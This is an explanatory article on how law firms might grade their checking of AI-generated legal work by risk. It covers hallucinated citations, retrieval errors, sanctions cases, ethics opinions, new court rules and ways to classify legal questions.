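# Risk-tiered supervision of AI output in legal practice

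## What it means to supervise AI output, and why lawyers would grade it

Supervising AI output in legal practice means checking what an AI tool has written before anyone relies on it, whether by filing it in court, sending it to a client or building further work on it. Lawyers already check junior colleagues' drafts this way, and the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it whatever tool produced the draft. A supervision protocol is a written rule for how much human checking each AI answer gets before use. A risk-tiered protocol requires more checking where an answer is more likely to be wrong or where a wrong answer would do more harm.

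A litigation lawyer might ask the same AI tool for a summary of a meeting she attended and for the last day on which her client can file an appeal. If the summary gets a point wrong, she will probably notice because she was there, and she can correct it with an email. She can't tell that the date is wrong by reading it or from memory, and a missed deadline can end the case. A single read-through is enough for the summary, but somebody has to check the date by opening the rule, confirming that it governs this court and this kind of order, and counting the days.

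AI research tools do give wrong answers about deadlines. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial tools on legal questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules to support the claim that deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to excuse lateness. The claim itself was probably wrong too, because the US Supreme Court had held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional.

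Checking all AI output as carefully as a deadline would take a lot of time. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, describes a lawyer who must decide what to check, what to keep and what to redo. Williams points to a "verification-value paradox": the faster AI produces text, the more there is to verify by hand, so the net gain is often negligible. The lawyer also cannot safely rely on her general impression of the tool. In his example, she has used it many times to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from a larger set of long ones, where it may fail in ways she has never seen. Grading answers one by one is an attempt to spend checking time where it is most useful.

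### How a legal AI tool produces an answer

These tools run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. If the model has only the question to work from, it composes an answer from patterns it learned in training. This process works badly for legal citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, told the news agency AFP that citations all follow the same format (party names, volume, reporter, page, year), so a model can produce one for a case that doesn't exist (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). He added that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up.

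Many research tools sold to lawyers therefore add a retrieval step, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first searches a database of cases, statutes and commentary for the passages that best match the question. It then gives the question and those passages to the language model, which writes an answer that cites them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. A model without retrieval has to rely on its training to give the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a method that is risky for obscure cases. With retrieval, the software looks up the case and the model copies the year from the record.

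Each step can still fail. Most retrieval systems match on similar wording, but the relevance of a legal text also depends on which court wrote it, when, and under what conditions the rule applies. A novel question may have no document that settles it. Even when the right exception is retrieved, a model may follow the general rule because its training data contained far more text about that rule. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that older tools invented citations, whereas tools with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. These errors are harder to spot, and understanding why requires some legal knowledge.

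### Which law counts

"Jurisdiction" here can mean either a court's power to decide a matter, as in the bankruptcy example, or the territory or legal system whose rules govern a question. The United States has a federal legal system and fifty state ones, and the same question about a non-compete clause can have opposite answers in neighboring states. An answer that does not specify the jurisdiction may be correct in one state but useless to a client in another.

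Courts within a jurisdiction form a hierarchy. A statute or decision that a court must follow is called binding, or controlling, authority. A federal trial judge in Mississippi must follow the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, and the US Supreme Court above it. A decision of the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, is only persuasive authority, so the judge may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. Even when a decision is binding, a court must follow only its holding, the point of law that the earlier court had to decide, and not every remark in the opinion. An AI tool can therefore quote a real judgment word for word and still overstate its authority.

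Legal authority can also go out of date, because legislatures amend statutes and higher courts reverse or overrule decisions. In one of the wrong answers that Magesh and colleagues collected, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the right test was the far more lenient rational basis review. *Casey* is a real case, and decades of legal writing treat it as the leading case, so a search by similarity of wording would naturally rank it high.

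Lawyers guard against this with a citator, a service that traces how later courts have treated a decision and flags decisions that have been overturned or weakened. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that commercial citators have existed for decades but come with paid research subscriptions. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks wrote the piece, is building a free one. A citator starts from a case the lawyer already has, so it is a poor guide to lines of authority that the AI answer omitted. It also does not show whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

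### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Williams divides the mistakes in AI-assisted drafting into two kinds. An error of commission is present in the output, such as an invented case, a misquotation or a misstated holding. The standard example is *Mata v. Avianca*. According to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. A search for *Varghese* in any case-law database would have exposed the problem within minutes.

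An error of omission is something missing that the output should contain. Williams reports that a New York judge named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, for instance briefs that ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court. Every case in such a brief may be real, current and fairly quoted, with nothing on the page to point to the missing decision. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot reveal the omission "even in principle", and that the only way to find it is to redo the research. That is slightly too strong, because a specialist who already knows the leading case will notice that it is absent, though a reviewer new to the field would not.

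Hicks matches common mistakes to the checks that catch them. A free lookup tool finds fake citations, and a citator finds overturned cases. Finding a real case cited for a point it does not make takes careful reading. Spotting a weak argument, one that concedes a point or drops a strong one from an earlier filing, takes a lawyer who knows the client and the matter. The checks are listed roughly in order of effort, and the easier ones catch only errors in what the output says, not omissions.

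### How many fabrications courts have found

Charlotin's database is the usual source for the size of the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026, ABA Journal) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin had listed 1,522 in late May. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

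Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The full set of fake citations that lawyers and litigants file is, he notes, necessarily wider. He also records errors other than fabrication. Working from an October total of 2,203, Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found that in 933 matters, about 42 per cent, somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

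The flow of new cases seems to be slowing. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he told her that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Demir is less hopeful about the models, citing research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. They could both be right if the improvement comes from retrieval tools or from lawyers who have learned to look cases up, but the database cannot be used to tell these causes apart. Charlotin adds cases as he learns of them, so the counts for recent quarters may still rise.

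Judges can also miss AI errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how a federal court in Mississippi issued a restraining order containing a nonexistent appellate decision, invented legislative text and declarations from fictitious people, after a law clerk used a generative AI tool. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took the case away from the judge.

The count's main weakness as a basis for a supervision protocol is that it consists almost entirely of errors of commission. A fake case gets into the database because somebody looked it up and a judge wrote about it. A brief that misses the controlling case usually loses, and nobody records that an AI tool was the reason. A firm that designed its checks around the database would be good at catching invented citations but might never look for missing ones.

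### The protocol in outline

In the kind of protocol examined here, a person or software first identifies the question type: looking up a rule, applying it to facts, predicting an outcome or advising on strategy. An evidence grade then rates how well the cited sources support the answer and how much legal force they have. Next, a gap check identifies anything missing that the answer depends on, whether a fact, a controlling authority or the jurisdiction. Those findings determine the supervision level, a person carries out the review that level requires, and a record shows what was done. Artigliere's *From Training to Execution* describes a working example of such a record. At the firm Hilgers, associates who use AI to prepare a brief write a short memo listing the materials, prompts and verification steps, and certify that they checked each citation against its source.

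The following four levels are an illustration and not a published standard:

1. **Spot check:** a person reads the answer and tests a few points in it.
2. **Check of every source:** a person opens each cited source and confirms that it exists, is still good law and supports the point.
3. **Independent research by a lawyer:** a lawyer researches the question afresh instead of working from the AI answer.
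4. **No use until a gap is filled:** nobody relies on the answer until someone supplies the missing fact, authority or jurisdiction.

The meeting summary gets a spot check. If the lawyer never told the tool which court issued the order, the appeal deadline falls under "no use until a gap is filled", however confident the answer sounds. Even after she names the court, a cautious protocol would have her work out the date herself. Checking every source should catch most errors of commission. The reason to do independent research as well is to catch errors of omission.

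Whether a written rule of this kind would change what lawyers do depends on why they fail to verify AI output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification. Williams blames the policy's vagueness, because it required verification without specifying how much the tool and the task called for. A graded protocol would specify that. Artigliere, a retired judge, instead attributes the sanctions cases to deadlines and workload, since most lawyers already know that they must verify. On his account, a more detailed rule in a policy manual changes little, and the check has to appear in the workflow when the lawyer uses the tool.

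A Louisiana case from May 2026, reported by The Straits Times, fits his view better. A law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, with seven false or misrepresented quotations in it. The lawyer had already been warned, so a protocol could have helped only if the clerk's discovery had automatically triggered escalation to a higher supervision level and if something had stopped the filing until the check was complete.

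Williams also raises a harder objection: legal institutions adopt procedures when they lack evidence. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, but not how severe the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Without those figures, a protocol's levels rest partly on guesswork. The objection is strongest at the lowest levels, where the protocol tells a lawyer that a spot check is enough. It is weaker at the highest levels, because a missed appeal deadline is clearly worse than a clumsy meeting summary, even without error rates. Researchers have tested several parts of a protocol separately, but nobody appears to have published a field test of a complete one.

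## The professional duties that set a minimum of checking

Lawyers' existing duties to clients and courts limit how far a firm can reduce its checking of AI output. Since 2024, ethics committees, judges and one state legislature have spelled out what those duties require when AI produces the draft. Much of this guidance lets firms match the level of checking to the risk, but some checks on court filings are required however reliable the tool and however minor the point.

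### Competence, supervision and candour

Each US state regulates its own lawyers. Most base their rules on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, published by the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association. Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill and preparation the work needs. Rule 5.1 requires reasonable supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 requires it for non-lawyer assistance, such as a paralegal's. Rule 3.3 requires candour to the court, which means a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a judge and must correct one she has already made.

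A lawyer who files an invented case without looking it up has failed in competence, even if she believed the case was real. If she then lies to the judge by calling it a typing error, she has also failed in candour. If an associate wrote the brief and a partner never asked how he had checked it, the partner may have failed in supervision. Courts have so far mostly pursued the lawyer who signed the filing. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes an apparently rare exception. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California fined Lenden Webb primarily for failing to oversee another lawyer at his firm, who had filed fabricated citations.

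The duty of candour offers limited protection against errors of omission. Rule 3.3 requires a lawyer to disclose controlling authority directly against her client that the other side has not cited, but only if she knows about it. If an AI tool misses such a case and nobody notices, she has not broken that rule. Her duty to search for it comes from the duty of competence, which does not prescribe a search method.

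### ABA Opinion 512 and the case for grading

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. In the committee's view, how much a lawyer must independently verify to meet the duty of competence depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, as the law firm Duane Morris notes in *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), but it is the main professional basis for graded review in the United States.

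For example, the committee said that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts may not need to read them all herself, provided she first tested the tool on a smaller subset and found its summaries accurate. The committee added that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete legal task "such as generating ideas", may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

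The Mississippi Bar repeated that last statement word for word in its Ethics Opinion 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify". National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (May 2026) calls the guidance wrong. It describes a lawyer who researches case law with a specialised tool she has used before without seeing it invent a case. The ABA's wording allows her to check less, and she may end up filing a fake citation.

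The critique's main argument is that vendors constantly change models, interfaces and guardrails, so past experience with a tool may not predict its current output. The ABA committee had itself called these tools "a rapidly moving target" and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues, in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Those were specialised tools, which the committee thought might need less checking.

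Personal experience would be weak evidence even if the tools never changed. If a tool gets one answer in twenty wrong, a lawyer who thoroughly checks twenty answers still has about a 36 per cent chance of finding no errors (0.95 to the power of 20). If she checks lightly, she will miss some errors, so the tool's record will look better than it should and will seem to justify checking lightly.

### How far the critique reaches

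A protocol might assign an answer a low supervision level because the tool is seldom wrong, an error would do little harm, or the reader would notice the error at once. The critique undermines only the first reason. For example, a lawyer who attended a meeting can still spot a mistake in the summary after the vendor has replaced the model. National Law Review ends by endorsing verification "according to risk", under which lawyers should treat output as unverified wherever it may affect legal advice, court filings, factual representations or client rights. This standard is still graded, but it doesn't depend on the tool's reputation.

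The ABA committee's wording makes the confusion easy. The sentence that allows less checking for idea generation also allows it for any tool built for legal practice, including one that finds cases. Generating ideas is low-risk because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes of a lawyer's time, and few people would demand a source check on a list of possible arguments. If the committee had tied the reduced checking to the task alone, the critique would have had much less basis.

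Testing a tool also provides better evidence than remembering how it performed before. According to the critique, a trial on a subset of contracts may support limited triage or a first pass, but the test should be recent, specific to the matter and run on the actual tool, workflow and documents. The critique also faults the ABA's example for ignoring both the consequences of missing a provision and whether the sample is representative. These conditions still allow sampling, but they are demanding because a vendor can change the retrieval software or the part that reads documents between the test and the real review.

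A protocol can therefore follow most of Opinion 512. It can reduce review for a low-risk task and rely on a fresh test for bulk work that the lawyer will not file. It should not reduce review because the product has "legal" in its name or because the lawyer has had no trouble with it.

### Two appeals in which nobody read the cases

In the immigration appeal *Lnu v. Blanche*, the opening brief cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. The reply brief cited real cases for rulings on subjects they do not discuss. The government's answering brief did not flag the fabricated citations.

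The Ninth Circuit's disciplinary order in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) describes how Sethi Law Group produced its briefs. An attorney prepared the statement of facts, and law graduates who were not yet licensed found the authorities and wrote the legal arguments. Mike Singh Sethi reviewed and signed the briefs, and William Rounds argued the appeal. The two lawyers told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" during their review, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

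The firm said it banned generative AI and required its brief writers to check all their citations. Sethi and Rounds said this was why they did not suspect AI when the errors surfaced, so the ban may have made the supervisors less watchful. The judges called the policy irrelevant. They said they were not punishing anyone for using AI, because a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing" and not while researching or drafting. Sethi could not excuse himself by saying that he had left the checking to subordinates or did not know what tools they used.

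The order also requires whoever submits a filing to read the authorities in it and make sure that they are real, properly attributed and accurately represented. Confirming that a case exists and is roughly on topic is not enough. The judges thought that misdescribed cases may do more harm in the long run than invented ones, because a quick look often won't reveal the error. They accepted that a minor typographical error in a citation is not always a violation.

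The lawyers argued that the bad citations supported points that were neither decisive nor hotly contested. The judges saw no reason why that should matter, since every claim in a brief needs real authority or a good-faith argument for changing the law. In a Ninth Circuit filing, background propositions therefore can't get the lighter check that a firm designing a graded review protocol might well have assigned them.

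The lawyers' conduct after the filing weighed heavily in the penalty. Rounds found the two fake cases while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then filed a motion in which he called them typographical errors and offered two real cases in their place, neither of which supported the points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that someone might have. Duane Morris reports that each lawyer received a $2,500 sanction, a six-month suspension from practice before the court, notice obligations and two years of certifying AI use. According to the court staff's summary of the order, prompt disclosure and an apology might have earned a lighter penalty. A lawyer who discovers a hallucination in her own filing must immediately tell the court and the other side, describe the error and explain where it came from.

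*Fletcher v. Experian* appears to have involved a simpler failure. Legal Newsline reports that Heather Hersh's firm was appealing sanctions over a poorly researched complaint when she filed a reply brief full of AI errors. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) quotes the court's finding that AI wrote "a substantial portion, if not all" of the brief, and that Hersh did not verify it. Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) puts the number of errors at 21. Hersh first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to clean up her prose. The judges found her answers evasive and misleading and ordered her to pay $2,500 within 30 days. Legal Newsline reports that she might have avoided the sanction by being open with them.

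The Fifth Circuit had no special AI rule to apply in *Fletcher*. It had considered one and received thirteen comments from judges, professors and practitioners, many of whom thought existing duties were enough. The court dropped the proposal and posted a notice reminding lawyers to review all filings for accuracy (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

The cases show different gaps in supervision. Sethi's firm had the people who wrote the arguments check the citations. None of them had a licence, and no lawyer checked the citations afterwards. Hersh filed machine-written text without checking it. An instruction that "citations must be verified" does not specify who must verify them, and the version Sethi's firm used did not prevent the errors.

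### What the new rules require

New York and California now have written rules on lawyers' use of AI, but these rules are less clear than the *Lnu* order about how a lawyer should check a citation.

The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026. Its policy for all the state's courts is that lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare papers, subject to their existing duties, and should not have to disclose it. The specific duty to check appears only in an appendix, in a model rule that each court may choose to adopt. Under that rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must "carefully review" it and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes or other material. A signature certifies that the signer's side has done so. The rule applies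 to people representing themselves as well as to lawyers.

The model rule's requirement of careful review binds lawyers only in courts that have adopted it, although the New York Unified Court System's own notice of 2 June presents it as applying to lawyers generally. Lawyers everywhere in the state remain subject to existing rules against false statements and frivolous arguments. Because individual judges also set their own AI rules, Mondaq advises litigators to find out at the start of a case whether the assigned court has adopted the model rule. The rule does not define careful review. It mentions fabrication but not the citing of a real case for something it never held, so lawyers have to look to their older duties for that.

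Governor Newsom signed California's SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and the statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, which the legislative tracking service GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 574* (2026), contains two duties to verify. The first requires a lawyer who uses generative AI in her practice to take "reasonable steps" to verify its output, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct errors in any material she uses. This duty covers letters to clients as well as briefs. The second applies only to court papers, whether or not anyone used AI. It prohibits filings that contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified".

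The legislature loosened the citation clause before passing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version refers to citations that *the* attorney responsible has not personally "read and verified". The final text, after a late amendment recorded in Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), says "an attorney" instead of "the attorney" and omits "read". If several lawyers at a firm are responsible for a brief, they could apparently divide the citations among themselves, and someone might argue that a lawyer can verify a citation without reading the case.

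That argument would be risky. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal held that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that decision in *Lnu*. SB 574 also expressly preserves the duty of competence. The safest interpretation is that the statute gives firms some choice over which responsible lawyer does the check but does not let that lawyer skip reading the authorities.

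Other parts of the statute are also unclear. Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) notes that the statute does not define "reasonable steps" or the practice of law that a lawyer may not delegate to AI. Lawyers must disclose to the court their use of generative AI for all documents they submit, but the statute does not specify the form or level of detail. A court may sanction a breach of the citation clause, but the lawyer generally has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper first. The court will ordinarily hold the law firm jointly responsible. The citation clause refers to verification by an attorney, so it is unclear how it applies to people who file without one.

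In Opinion 705 (2025), which is advisory, Texas's professional ethics committee told lawyers always to verify the accuracy of any response from a generative AI tool. It compared relying on AI to relying on an inexperienced or overconfident non-lawyer assistant, and made no exception for specialised or familiar tools. The advice covers research, drafting and communication. Lawyers must remove false results and also make sure that the content supports the client's interests. The committee did not explain how thorough the check should be, or whether a lawyer may delegate part of it.

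### The English position

England and Wales have no separate AI rulebook for lawyers. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* in June 2025, the High Court's Divisional Court dealt with filings that contained fictitious authorities and real ones that did not support the argument. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* reports that one lawyer had relied on his client's AI research without independently checking it. The judges called this a "lamentable failure". They concluded that more guidance would not be enough and invited the professional bodies to consider further measures urgently.

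Guidance for judges, updated in October 2025, warns that public chatbots can fabricate cases, quotations and legislation, and says judges may need to remind lawyers to verify AI research independently. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, tells its members to take "positive steps" to ensure that filed material is accurate and comes from genuine sources, and to check AI output against authoritative sources. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which disciplines solicitors, holds a designated officer in each firm responsible for compliance when the firm adopts new technology, and supervisors remain accountable for work they delegate. Solicitors Journal's account of these duties makes clear who is responsible, but not how the checking must be done. It reports nothing that specifies who in a firm must open each source, or that allows a lighter check for a trusted tool.

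### What a protocol may vary

For court filings, a protocol that has to work across these jurisdictions should require at least a check of every source, as described earlier, and of every quotation. A spot check is not enough for anything that goes to a court. A lawyer responsible for the filing must do the checking, and in the Ninth Circuit that lawyer must be the signer. This checking may use up much of the time that AI saves, but neither the rules nor the two appeals courts make an allowance for that.

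The duty applies when a lawyer signs, so a firm has to reassign the level of checking whenever the use of an answer changes. An associate may reasonably spot-check an AI research note that she wants only as a list of ideas. If a colleague pastes two paragraphs of it into a brief a month later, their citations need the full check, and the earlier spot-check does not count towards it. In California, the firm will also need to know by then that AI produced those paragraphs, because it has to disclose that to the court.

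The protocol can be more flexible for work that isn't filed in court, but Texas's advice and California's "reasonable steps" still rule out a level at which nobody checks anything. Firms have the most discretion over errors of omission, because none of these rules sets how long a lawyer must search for a controlling decision that the AI tool missed. A firm has to decide that based on the question and what the client stands to lose.

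## Sorting legal questions and tasks by type

To decide how much checking to do beyond the professional minimum, a firm needs to know what kind of question the AI tool answered and how the answer will be used. The protocol assigns this assessment to a classifier, which can be a lawyer with a short form or software. The classifier uses the question, the intended use of the answer and the people who will rely on it to assign a question type and a separate rating of the harm a wrong answer could do.

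Two lawyers might both ask how long a losing party has to appeal. One is preparing a training handout that a colleague will edit, and the other has a client who must decide this week whether to appeal. The question type is the same, but the second lawyer's answer needs a higher harm rating. The classifier can assign that rating only if she also states how she will use the answer.

### Difficulty and harm

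Difficulty is how likely the tool is to get a question of this kind wrong. Harm is how badly a wrong answer could hurt the client or anyone else who relies on it. Counting the days to a deadline is simple arithmetic, yet missed deadlines account for 28 per cent of malpractice claims and 34 per cent of damages, according to a 2019 bulletin for Oregon lawyers cited in *Closing the Loop*, a proposal for machine-checked legal reasoning (Heydari and Leowald, 2026). Predicting how an appeals court will read a new statute is much harder, but a mistake does little harm if the answer is only for an internal lunchtime talk.

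A firm that combines the two into one score might rate both tasks "medium" and give them the same review. The deadline needs a short check that somebody is certain to do, such as a second person counting the days. The statute question needs a specialist or fresh research if a client comes to depend on it.

Some schemes also include a third property, how easily a reader would notice the error. It should be separate from the other two because it depends on who the reader is and what she already knows.

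### Six question types in one appeal

Suppose a company loses a contract case in a US federal trial court and its lawyer asks an AI tool about an appeal. Her questions could fall into six types, which form a working list rather than a professional standard.

"How long does the losing party have to appeal?" is a rule lookup. The answer is usually 30 days from the entry of judgment, but 60 if the federal government is a party, so a tool can quote the general rule accurately and still be wrong. "What is the last day?" is a calculation from a rule. If the court entered judgment on Thursday 5 November 2026, the thirtieth day is Saturday 5 December, so the deadline moves to Monday 7 December.

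Now suppose the lawyer was in hospital and missed the date. For a short time afterwards, the trial judge may extend the deadline if the company shows "excusable neglect" or good cause. The words of the rule do not settle whether this illness qualifies, which is an application to facts. If she asks how courts in her region have treated lawyers' illnesses, she is asking for a synthesis across authorities. The tool has to find the decisions, reconcile them and give more weight to the binding ones. Omissions are a particular danger here, because one missing decision can reverse the pattern.

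"How likely is this judge to grant the extension?" calls for a prediction. No source contains the answer, and even the ruling will not show whether a forecast of 70 per cent was good. "Should the company appeal or accept the settlement offer?" is a question of strategy that depends partly on the law and partly on the client's finances, patience and aims, some of which may not have been entered into the tool.

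The list runs roughly from questions a lawyer can answer from a single text to those that cannot be answered from any text, but it does not rank them by difficulty. For example, a tool may fail to find an obscure local filing rule but apply a doctrine quite well when thousands of published opinions discuss it.

### What a machine check can guarantee

Heydari and Leowald divide legal questions into bound determinations, which leave no room for competing interpretations, and open-textured ones, on which reasonable lawyers can disagree. In an example they borrow from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but its wording does not settle whether it covers a bicycle or a tank on a war memorial.

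In the proposed system, a language model translates legal rules into a formal program, written in an extension of Catala, a programming language designed for law. A separate and much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each operation applies to the right kind of object and that no possible input breaks a stated condition, such as that a tax bill is never negative. If the translation fails, the model tries again. Once a translation passes, its results are certain to follow from the rules as the program states them. The model writes a plain-language explanation only afterwards, so a bad explanation cannot change the result.

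Their example of a bound determination is the German civil code's method of counting time. When an event starts a period, the day of the event does not count. A one-month period ends on the same-numbered day of the next month, or on the last day of that month if there is no such day. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. So if a letter that arrives on Saturday 31 January 2026 starts a one-month period, the period nominally ends on Saturday 28 February, and the deadline is Monday 2 March. The kernel could certify that this date follows from the encoded rules.

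The kernel could not certify that the encoded rules match the civil code. For example, if the translation wrongly counted the day of the event, one month from 10 March would come out as 9 April instead of 10 April. The kernel tests, among other conditions, that the deadline does not fall before the event and that the weekend adjustment never makes it earlier, and the wrong date would pass both tests. Heydari and Leowald call this problem the specification gap. They would narrow it by running worked examples from legal commentaries, generating unusual test cases automatically and printing the code beside the statute so that lawyers can compare them.

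For open-textured questions, the guarantee covers only the structure of the argument. Heydari and Leowald use the example of whether the US Congress may regulate an activity under its power over interstate commerce. On their account, one branch of the test has five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate commerce is too remote. The kernel can confirm that an analysis addresses all five in the right order and draws a conclusion consistent with its findings. However, the language model still decides whether the activity is economic, and the kernel cannot detect a poor judgment on that point.

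Choosing the structure can itself involve a contested point of law. In their program, if the activity is not economic, the other factors cannot justify the regulation. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. A kernel that enforced the program's stricter rule would reject an argument the Court left open.

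Precedent also changes which questions are open and which are rule lookups. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress could regulate marijuana grown at home for medical use, and a lower court with the same facts must now follow that ruling. Heydari and Leowald argue that open questions steadily close in this way, but a case in one of their footnotes shows the risk of relying on that too soon. In *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, a federal appeals court treated a dredge's legal status as settled by its earlier ruling that a comparable platform was not a vessel. The Supreme Court reversed and held that the dredge was a vessel. A classifier that labeled this question a rule lookup would have described the appeals court's precedent correctly but been wrong about the outcome.

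The proposal has no benchmark results yet. Heydari and Leowald cite a study in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8 per cent of the time, but valid code can still encode the wrong rule. A firm can still use their distinction without the software. A second person or a simple date calculator can confirm most lookups and calculations. For application and synthesis, a checklist can show that the draft covers every required element, but a lawyer then has to judge what it says about each. Prediction and strategy do not follow from legal premises alone, so neither guarantee settles them.

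### The court consortium's risk levels

Most published schemes use broader categories than these six. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) sets out four risk levels for courts and lawyers. The consortium is a joint project of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells AI research tools.

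| Risk level | Examples | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Spellcheck, meeting summaries, first drafts of emails, courthouse wayfinding kiosks | A person monitors the output generally ("human on the loop") |
| Moderate | Research on a reliable platform, transcription, help with routine procedural filings | A person verifies and, where necessary, revises the output before use ("human in the loop") |
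| High | Substantive briefs, judicial opinions, predictions of reoffending | Human in the loop, with the final legal determination left to a person |
| Unacceptable | Automated decisions about incarceration, housing or family relations; assessing a witness's credibility | AI must not make the decision, even with a human in the loop |

The consortium sorts AI output by its use and possible harm, but also considers how difficult the task is and how visible errors are. Minimal-risk output is unlikely to hurt anyone and easy to verify. Moderate-risk uses involve no "independent legal interpretation", and their errors are "typically discoverable and rectifiable". That description of errors is optimistic for legal research, where omissions are hard to spot. It is also optimistic for routine filings such as notices of appeal, because filing one late can end the case.

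The boundary between moderate and high risk is also hard to apply. If a lawyer asks a research tool whether her illness counts as excusable neglect, she is both doing legal research, a moderate-risk task, and having the tool apply law to facts, a high-risk one. The choice of level matters less than it might seem, because both require a human in the loop. For some high-risk tools, the consortium asks for "rigorous" oversight but doesn't list the extra steps, so a firm would have to write them itself.

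The risk level also does not depend on the quality of the answer. Two answers to the same research question are both moderate risk, even if one relies on a controlling decision and the other on a repealed statute.

The consortium acknowledges that risk lies on a continuum. In *Generative AI in legal*, a commentary for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Runyon (2025) gives the example of a scheduling tool that normally carries minimal risk but becomes high risk in urgent national security cases. She also quotes a Korean judge, Bowon Kwon, who warns that "you can't just rely on categories" and suggests asking whether one would delegate the task to another person. That is a good test of whether to use AI at all, but it is less useful for deciding how closely to check the result, since lawyers delegate plenty of work that they then review line by line.

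### The New York City Bar committee's five factors

On 12 August 2026 a committee of the New York City Bar Association published a policy paper on AI in legal work for start-ups and venture capital investors. Keckley (2026) reports in *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* that the committee concluded AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment".

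Clio's *Beyond the NYC Bar's AI Framework* describes a committee's method for deciding whether AI should draft or review a document. The committee considers whether the document follows a standard form, how complex it is, how far lawyers tailor it to each matter, how much experience the firm has with that kind of document, and how much negotiation to expect. It rates board minutes, non-disclosure agreements and the founding papers of ordinary corporations as highly suitable for AI. It rates employment offer letters as moderately suitable and gives a low rating to shareholder agreements, merger agreements and the founding papers of limited liability companies.

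These factors mostly measure difficulty. None of them concerns how much harm an error could do, so a non-disclosure agreement counts as highly suitable even when it protects the secret on which the client's whole business depends. The committee partly makes up for this by naming what could go wrong with each document, such as a clerical slip or the wrong tax treatment. The experience factor is useful despite the criticism of lawyers who trust familiar tools, because it concerns the firm's experience with the document, not with the tool. A lawyer who has drafted fifty shareholder agreements is more likely to notice a missing clause.

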